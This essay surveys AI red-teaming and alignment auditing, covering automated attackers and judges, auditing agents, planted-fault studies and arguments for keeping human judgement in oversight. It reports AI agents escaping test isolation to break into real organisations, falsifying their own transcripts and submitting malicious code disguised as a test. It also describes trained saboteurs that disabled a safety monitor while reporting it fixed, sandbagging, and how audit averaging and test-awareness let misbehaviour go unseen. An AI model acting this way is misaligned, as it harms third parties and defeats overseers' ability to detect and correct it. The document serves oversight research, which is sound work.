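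AI can also do the first sorting of findings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), written by the developers of an automated platform, describes a test of Meta's Llama Scout model that produced 573 findings. The platform scored each one for severity and rated 34.4% of them (about 197) critical. It listed each successful prompt with the model's response, so someone still has to work out how many separate repairs are needed.

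Severity also depends on facts outside the response, such as how the model is being used. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, the same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the teams responsible for each product decide how to reduce them. They can't remove every weakness, so they aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

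Developers can also repair a model without deciding what to do about each finding. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks so that it would learn to resist them. People still had to decide which failures to target and how much unnecessary refusal to accept in return.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

An automated attacker usually needs an automated judge, because it makes far more attempts than people can read. Choosing that judge also means choosing a definition of harm, often without stating it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging software.

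They then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses to one kind of attack, half from each of two Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand. Two of the automated judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack:

| Judge | Attacks that succeeded on Llama-2 | Attacks that succeeded on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
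| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many responses to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation was given the response without the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Although all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of those were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator considered successful.

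*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance. People had labelled only responses that another AI judge had called harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The result therefore describes difficult cases, but these cases determine a reported success rate.

False alarms also accumulate when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose a judge mislabels one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful. An attacker that makes 1,000 attempts at a goal then has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if all the target's responses are harmless. If the attacker learns from the judge's verdicts, as Tava's did, it may also learn to fool the judge.

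AI judges do much better when a transcript can show whether an attack succeeded, as when an agent sends a file, than when the answer requires a standard, as when deciding whether a story is harmful. *ASPI* (2026) asked people and AI judges whether an attack had made an agent do what the attacker wanted. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.905 between AI judges and people, and 0.775 among people. When they judged how useful the agent's work was, kappa was only 0.540 between AI judges and people, and 0.505 among people.

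People don't automatically judge harm by a better standard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* let annotators count a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, and found it hard to tell whether claims about an unfamiliar country were false. Microsoft uses AI to assess simple cases, such as explicit hate speech, but asks specialists to assess material about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons.

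Appeals are one way to combine AI and human judging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest with $171,800 in prizes, in which AI judged each attack immediately and human experts from UK AISI were available to rule on appeals. Appeals are better at correcting cases where the AI missed a successful attack than cases where it counted a failed attack as a success, because contestants have no reason to appeal a verdict in their favour.

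### Creativity and context

GPT-Red's results make it hard to argue that people must supply the creativity. During training, GPT-Red progressed from crude attacks to an elaborate kind that was new to OpenAI and that outside researchers discovered independently at about the same time. In *AgenticRed* (2026), an AI model designed whole red-teaming systems, starting from an archive of earlier designs. Within six generations, it produced a system that beat the best in the archive by 36 per cent or 36 percentage points (the reported gain can be read either way) when attacking an old Llama model. The researchers thought some of its strategies were new, not just recombinations. But the process worked much worse with a weaker model as the designer, and they believe such systems still need fundamental ideas from people.

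In both projects, people had already chosen the goals. Finding a new way to make an agent leak data is different from realising that a new product could cause a kind of harm nobody has tested for. Microsoft's team, for example, examined how chatbots respond to users who are grieving or considering self-harm, and worked with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for such tests. These users aren't attackers, so a program that searches for ways to defeat safeguards might never test conversations like theirs.

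The choice of goals affects how often attacks succeed almost as much as the choice of target model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote them to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If the success rate started at 17%, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

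Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, although the five original texts also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks a test covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". If a test finds few harms of some kind, its instructions may simply have been poor at eliciting them.

Local and personal knowledge can help people choose the goals. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a project in which students in the Global South tested image generators for harms specific to their regions. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited people targeted by stereotypes to look for harmful stereotypes in language models. Such people may recognise an insult that an outsider would miss. But none of these studies compared people with AI at proposing new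 kinds of harm, so the human advantage is plausible but unproven. An AI model might suggest many of the same harms if asked.

### Setting the limits of a test

Before a test begins, someone has to decide what the red team may attack (the scope) and make sure that it can't reach anything else (isolation). Both require judging what the AI attacker might do, so they are oversight tasks too.

OpenAI deliberately made an exception for GPT-Red by letting it attack a real vending machine business in the company's office, where an AI agent handled prices and orders. GPT-Red was allowed to try to lower a price, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order. It practised in a simulation and then succeeded at all three. With wider permission, it might have affected suppliers or customers who had nothing to do with the test.

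Tava excluded live systems, allowed connections only to approved addresses, and included a switch to stop the work. These limits don't depend on the attacker understanding or obeying its instructions.

Incidents in 2026 showed what happens when such limits fail. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

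A setup mistake in an ordinary evaluation produces a wrong score, but here it harmed people outside the test. Automation also increases the damage a single mistake can do, because many agents may run with the same settings before anyone notices. A person who realises that a target belongs to a real company can stop and ask, but an agent may continue, especially if it mistakes the target for part of the exercise.

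AI can help check that attacks stay within set limits. OpenAI used programs and AI judges to reject attacks that changed parts of a system a real attacker could not reach. These checks determine whether an attack counts, but they don't by themselves stop an agent from escaping its test environment. As attackers become more capable, developers need to test that environment's isolation as carefully as they test the model.

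### Disturbing material

Red-teamers can spend their days reading about violence, abuse and self-harm. Social media moderators do too, but red-teamers often have to help create the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how they play roles and draw harmful content out of a model through conversation. In interviews for *AURA* (2024), researchers found that the better people were at this, the worse they could feel about themselves.

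There is little direct research on how red-teaming affects mental health. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical interviews to study content moderators and concluded that the work may put some of them at greater risk, but did not show that it causes illness. The researchers suggest that red-teamers could face similar risks, but they did not test this. However, participants in an early Anthropic red-teaming project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), generally enjoyed the work.

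That project warned participants about the material, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and paid them for their time so that they had no quota to meet. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also recommends breaks and a choice of topics.

Automation can remove the part of the work that makes people feel responsible. One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because someone else had come up with them. Having an AI write the attacks could provide the same relief. But Feffer and colleagues, who automated both the attacks and the judging, still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. They warn that people who review automated attacks face exposure similar to that of people who write their own.

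AI attackers could even increase red-teamers' exposure to disturbing responses. Suppose a red-teamer makes 100 attempts a day and sees five disturbing responses. An AI attacker makes 10,000 attempts a day and gets 500. If the red-teamer reviews a fifth of those, they see 100 a day instead of five. The developer could limit this by showing people only the responses on which several AI judges disagree, but nobody would catch the mistakes that the judges share.

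## What is left for human auditors

An alignment audit has seven tasks: choosing the question, obtaining access to the model and its records, creating situations that might bring out bad behaviour, reading the transcripts, forming and testing hypotheses, judging how serious the findings are, and signing the report. AI agents can now create the situations, read the transcripts and investigate hypotheses on a scale that no human team could match. But they still miss many hidden behaviours and sometimes lose track of evidence in transcripts they have already summarised correctly.

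### How auditing agents work

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses two AI models to test a third. A researcher writes a short scenario description, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools that model uses. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. According to *Petri*, Anthropic's announcement of the tool, researchers can test a hypothesis about a model with only minutes of hands-on work, but they still have to supply the hypothesis.

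*Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarises how Anthropic uses this method on new models, describes 2,300 sessions per model. The sessions are based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The auditor model can rewind a conversation to try another approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue.

Other agents have to find out for themselves what is wrong with a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to test these "investigator" agents. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

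The investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a target model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model decides whether any of them is right. The researchers ran this 16 times per target for each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
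| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the target adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many plain texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The plain-text method can reveal what a model learned in training because the target isn't answering as an assistant. But without the helper model, the method made almost no difference, and the investigator never tried it in two thirds of those runs. The honesty adjustment did harm because the adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

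Success also depended heavily on how the target model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

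A developer could run the investigator agent many times, but someone then has to sort through its guesses. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. If that is its true success rate, 16 runs have about a 64% chance of producing at least one correct guess. They also produce 160 guesses, and in a real audit nobody knows beforehand which ones are correct.

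The investigators sometimes had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, a tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to coding problems. The investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easier than thinking of the right one.

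### How agents compare with human teams

The closest comparison between agents and people comes from a model that Anthropic trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three of four human teams discovered the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single investigator agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

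With only four teams, people's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Anthropic had also used the same model while developing the agents, which may have inflated the agents' score. But the agents ran on models more than a year old, so agents running on current models may do considerably better.

The project had two other agents. One built a test for a behaviour from a description of it, and in 88% of runs the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

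These success rates come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but testing for a known behaviour is probably easier than discovering an unknown one. Transluce, an AI research organisation, trained investigator agents for the easier task. Sheshadri and colleagues say these agents search for prompts that elicit a harmful behaviour specified in advance.

People don't reliably find hidden behaviours either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a human team to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The team could not reliably do this from the models' outputs alone. The researchers nevertheless wrote in December 2025 that detection was "still best performed by humans", because auditing agents had severe limitations. They could not measure the size of the human advantage because they had only one human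 team, which could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers.

### How a person found two more saboteurs

A later experiment shows more precisely what a person can add to an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. For example, when asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the monitor was fixed.

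The researchers ran Petri on all five models with the settings they would use before a real release, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he got all five right. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

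On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three. It had almost always described and scored the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them into an overall report. If 10 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, which looks no different from a harmless model's score. All five models were also more erratic than a normal Claude model, which made the real sabotage even harder to see in the totals.

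Reading every transcript in two hours would have allowed less than four seconds for each, so Bowman mainly read the ones with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Transcripts that the judge model had marked as bizarre were especially useful.

This human contribution may not last. A developer could easily program the audit to pass its highest-scoring transcripts to another AI model instead of just averaging their scores with the rest. Deciding what the evidence proves would be harder to automate. In one transcript, a harmless model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Bowman found no other clear sabotage by that model and did not conclude that it was a saboteur.

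His reading also missed evidence. The researchers later had one saboteur write in a role other than the assistant's, starting from the words "The next time I'm deployed", and it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. These saboteurs were also easier to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, there might be no incriminating transcript for a person to find.

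### Why planted faults may be easier to find

To measure an auditor's success, researchers need to know the right answer, so they plant the faults themselves. But planted faults may differ from the ones that arise in ordinary training.

Teaching a model one narrow behaviour can leave recognisable traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training changes a small part of the model's internal activity, which an auditor can read. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be more diffuse. The training material can also reveal the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, one model praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. When the investigator had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic.

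Auditors in these experiments also usually know there is something to find. This matters because even a good auditor raises false alarms. Suppose an auditor reports a hidden goal in 80% of the models that have one and in 10% of those that don't. If half the models have hidden goals, about 89% of the auditor's reports are correct. If one model in a hundred has one, only about 7% are correct, and the rest are false alarms that people have to investigate. *AuditBench* can't measure this problem, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

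Some natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas a model with a natural fault may not hide it. Anthropic's agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted, such as the tendency of Claude Opus 4 to drift into a state its developers called "spiritual bliss". Success on planted faults therefore shows that a method can work, but not what share of natural faults it would find.

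### What system cards reveal

Before a release, developers report their audit results in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned so far on its automated behavioural audit, with better scores than three earlier models on various measures. People write the audit's scenarios, but AI models hold the conversations and assign the scores.

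This claim is about how Opus 5 ranks against other models, and it doesn't show that Opus 5 is safe. Treutlein and colleagues explain that audit scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they can be used to compare models but have no absolute meaning.

Anthropic also uses other evidence. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on informal reports from people who tried the model, monitoring of its use inside the company, and a review of its training data. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. An Anthropic card from February 2026 lists autonomous follow-up investigations and an overall assessment of the risk of serious sabotage.

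AI models therefore help produce the evidence, investigate it further and review the company's account of it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, argues that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. It claims that the card states some conclusions more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

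According to the same critique, Anthropic underestimates how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic has tried to make its audits more realistic, and a later version of Petri includes a program that checks whether a scenario looks like real use. Its developers adjusted the tool until models' reasoning mentioned being tested less often, but they had no firm evidence on how often models recognised a test without mentioning it.

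Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easy it was to tell audit transcripts from real ones. Giving the auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the transcripts' average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated on their coding tasks about as often as before. This is mildly reassuring about older results for this kind of cheating, though a model hiding something more serious might respond differently.

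A person still has a say in an audit's conclusion, since Bowman's job in real audits resembles his job in the experiment. But human auditors depend on AI models to show them the right transcripts. Neither the models nor the people caught the misalignment behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents in time.

### Investigating more text than people can read

After an incident, auditors don't have to create test situations, but they may have far too much to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual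 agents' actions and reasoning.

The board alone was almost small enough for people to read, but the transcripts were too long. Not counting files, the board contained about 63,000 messages, which three people could have read in about 58 hours each at ten seconds per message. The messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading at a normal speed would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

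The investigators therefore used AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

They also had to find out whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three of those agents in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its own larger test traced about a quarter of such messages. Most of the relevant activity was clearly missing.

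OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. This time an AI agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them. For another six, it found the agent or script that was probably responsible, and for the last one it found no source. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one failure in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95% from sampling error alone.

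This kind of check is valuable because no one has to read the whole record. It also led to better access, since OpenAI learned from the poor result on the second visit what was missing. The AI agent may have made mistakes tracing the messages, but if it missed a writer who was there, the record would only look less complete than it was. A wrong match would be more misleading, but a person can check a claimed match by reading one passage in one transcript.

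To find out what the agents had done, GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports for the investigators. The AI agents still wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis for three of the twelve searches.

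The results depended on what the investigators thought to look for. An early search for deception missed that some agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts, making a command appear to have produced a different result. After follow-up work revealed a few examples, the investigators searched specifically for this behaviour and found at least 96 successful cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. The new search still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

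AI agents also misjudged how serious the behaviour was. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look like a harmless test. The AI agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

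The investigators caught this mistake by examining the episode themselves, but they could not do that for everything. In one early draft, an AI agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. METR expects that other errors remain. It believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' mistakes, but that without AI, people could not have completed a similar investigation in the time available.

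The investigators compared the AI's work with a reliable record where they could. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so AI agents helped reconstruct the times from clues such as clock readings. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were correct to within a few minutes. The investigators had no such record to show whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

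### Independence and human judgement

Independence from the developer and reliance on human judgement are separate properties of an audit. Treutlein and colleagues' audit depended on the judgement of a person who worked for the company whose models he was auditing. An outside organisation could instead run an automated audit and publish the scores without anyone reading a transcript. Such an audit is becoming easier to run. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

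METR's investigation had both, with limits on each. METR accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, and its staff wrote the conclusions. But OpenAI set the period METR could investigate, could remove confidential information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

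The investigators also could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI had withdrawn. They could read what its agents had done but could not test what the agents would do in a slightly different situation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. AI can't substitute for that access, because an agent can only analyse the records and models that the developer makes available.

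Another problem was that METR's analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in the analysis, but could not rule this out and was not confident that it would have detected a lie. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work. But the first developer would then have to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts, and the two models might still make some of the same mistakes.

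A rule that requires only an independent auditor would not address this problem, because an outside firm could satisfy it by having AI agents read everything and a partner sign the result. To require human judgement, the rule would have to specify what people must examine themselves, such as a random sample of transcripts and the original evidence for every serious finding. METR's investigators did some of this; otherwise, their report might have described the malicious submission the way their AI agents did.

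## Judgements reserved to people by value, authority or liability

METR's investigators had to read the malicious submission themselves because their AI agents had misjudged it. That reason for human judgement would disappear if the agents stopped making such mistakes. Three other arguments for leaving some tasks to people would apply even if AI were more accurate: people are the source of information about human values, only someone with a mandate may decide for others, and someone must answer for the result. All three justify reserving some oversight tasks for people, but rarely the rating of individual items.

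### People as the source of human values

In a post about the research behind the fact-checking experiments, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues claimed that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. They thought people would probably always have to confirm that AI systems act according to those values, because the values keep changing.

One commenter objected that people's answers don't give direct access to some underlying truth, because people answer the same question differently in different contexts. On reflection, they sometimes also reject their own answer, perhaps even in favour of an AI's.

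In their reply, Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word. People under time pressure can be wrong about their own values and about what those values imply. The claim was about where the information comes from, and it has four premises:

1. Something is a human value only if people hold it.
2. An AI system acts in accordance with human values only if people, under the best conditions for judging, would find its actions desirable.
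3. Both are facts about people, so people have to be the source of information about them.
4. Human values change, so old information goes out of date.

The commenter accepted that people are the source, but not that they have to keep taking part. The commenter argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that could predict the committee's answers would make its meetings unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would have to check whether the predictions were accurate. If they were, people could contribute less from then on, but the checks would have to be repeated because values change.

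### When a model predicts a considered choice

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 preference labels that reflect what raters would choose after an hour's thought with all the relevant facts. The raters' three-minute ratings match that choice 75% of the time, and a model's predictions match it 90% of the time. The developer should train on the model's predictions, because they are closer to what the raters would want.

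But the developer has to collect some considered choices to learn the 90% figure. A random sample of 200 would take 200 hours and estimate the figure to within about four percentage points, whereas quick ratings of all 100,000 pairs would take 5,000 hours. The argument from values is therefore a reason to keep a small amount of slow work, but not the quick ratings.

A considered choice is also a less stable standard than this example suggests. The commenter pointed out that people's conclusions depend on somewhat arbitrary things, such as what they have read and how someone framed the arguments. Suppose raters consider every pair twice, with different background reading each time, and reach opposite conclusions on 15% of the pairs. A model can then match the two sets of choices at most 92.5% of the time on average, and someone has to decide which background reading prepared the raters better.

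Bridgers and colleagues suggest that AI could help people to deliberate, for example by countering their biases. But a model that helps people deliberate may also move them towards its own predictions and then score well when tested against their answers, much as happened with the AI's suggested labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. The developer would need to test the model against some considered choices that people had made without its help.

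Human raters aren't authorities on other people's preferences just because they are human. When Shi and colleagues asked raters and Sonnet which of two replies a user had preferred, the raters' combined answer was right less often than Sonnet's. Both were guessing at a preference that the user could state directly.

### What human input can and cannot supply

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), point out that human judgement enters every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing models and supervising them at work. This describes how developers train models today. It doesn't show that people have to make each of those judgements, or that they make them well. The paper lists five bottlenecks in human supervision:

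- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- Their values differ and conflict.
- They have limited attention and can judge only so much material.
- They find it hard to reason about what would happen in other circumstances.
- They often lack the expertise to verify an AI's work.

More human input can reveal how people's values differ, but it can't turn them into a single set or make up for missing expertise. For example, only a patient can decide how much pain they would accept for another year of life, but they usually can't tell whether a treatment that an AI proposes would give them that year.

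The argument from values therefore applies to questions about what people want, but not to whether an AI system will provide it. Much of what red-teamers and auditors investigate is factual, such as whether an agent leaked a file or a model has a hidden goal. If AI becomes better at answering those questions, this argument gives no reason to leave them to people.

AI may also change the values it is supposed to follow. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others ask how alignment should deal with this. Suppose years of talking to a chatbot make its users fonder of flattery. When they later approve of flattering replies, their approval is sincere, but the chatbot helped produce it. Asking them again would not reveal the change. The developer would need records of their earlier preferences or a comparison with people who had not used the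 chatbot.

### Who may decide for others

Some decisions bind people who did not make them. According to the argument from authority, making such a decision legitimately requires a mandate from those people or from a procedure they accept. Being right more often does not provide one. For example, a pollster who could forecast every election perfectly would still have no right to cancel the vote and appoint the winner. AI systems have no such mandate, so a person or institution that has one must decide.

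People with authority can delegate it, which weakens the argument for reserving judgements to them. A board could adopt a rule that the company releases any model below a certain risk score, just as a legislature can let an agency set safety limits. People would then still need to choose the rule and keep the power to withdraw it, but they wouldn't need to decide on each model. They may also have good reasons to delegate. If a human board approved a dangerous model three times in a hundred and an AI system did so only once, the people at risk might prefer to let the AI decide.

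Approving a release combines a factual question with a question of authority. Suppose an audit puts the probability of serious misbehaviour at 2%. An AI system might estimate that figure better than any person could, but whether 2% is acceptable depends on who would benefit, who would be harmed, and whether they had any say. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as this kind of governance question, about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

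An AI developer's owners may give a manager authority to decide what the company sells, but most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm never gave the company permission to take that risk. A manager's signature on each release doesn't supply that permission. A regulator with a mandate from the public would come closer to supplying it.

Authority is also of little use without good information. A manager with the right to refuse a release has no reason to do so if their only evidence is an overly optimistic safety assessment.

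The argument from authority is most convincing when someone has to choose whose preferences count. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers an assistant could give about a religious minority. Among the 900 people outside the minority, 60% prefer answer A, while 90% of the 100 members prefer answer B. A wins with 55% if every person counts equally, but B wins with 65% if the two groups count equally.

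A model that predicted all 1,000 preferences perfectly would still not show which result to use. It could predict which counting method people would favour, but someone would then have to decide how to count those answers. Political institutions stop this regress with procedures that people accept in advance, such as elections with fixed rules. In preference labelling, the developer usually settles the matter by choosing the raters and how to combine their labels, whether or not anyone there sees this as a decision about whose preferences count.

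### Someone has to answer for the result

The argument from liability has three premises:

1. When a decision harms people, someone must answer for it, by explaining it, paying compensation or accepting punishment.
2. An AI system can't do this in a way that gives people justice.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what they could have foreseen and prevented.

A person with real control should therefore be responsible for the decision. The usual objection is that organisations can easily keep someone to take the blame without giving them any control.

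*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be accountable to society in the same way, but the blame often falls on someone who had little control.

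At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators relied on misleading readings. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters, and designers had built a confusing control room.

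In aviation, the rules themselves can create this mismatch. American regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" on operating an aircraft, even though software does much of the flying. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

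After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down. But investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not operate while that software was driving.

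Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish's examples concern public blame, not legal liability, and because they are famous accidents, they don't show how common moral crumple zones are.

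*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. Suppose a reviewer approves 400 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If 1% of the actions are harmful and the reviewer catches a quarter of those, three harmful actions a day go ahead with the reviewer's approval. To do better, the reviewer would need more time and a way to see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent's own account.

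Reviewers also need the power to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that people may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to be right. Some overseers have no such power. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

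The argument from liability doesn't require a person to check every item. A car manufacturer can be liable for faulty brakes even if nobody inspected the car, and a developer can be liable for the effects of its training data even if an AI rater produced the labels. Liability is most useful when it falls on people who can change the conditions of the work. An executive who expects to be blamed for a dangerous release can demand a longer audit or postpone the launch. A contractor paid hourly to approve agents' actions can do neither, so making them liable does little for safety.

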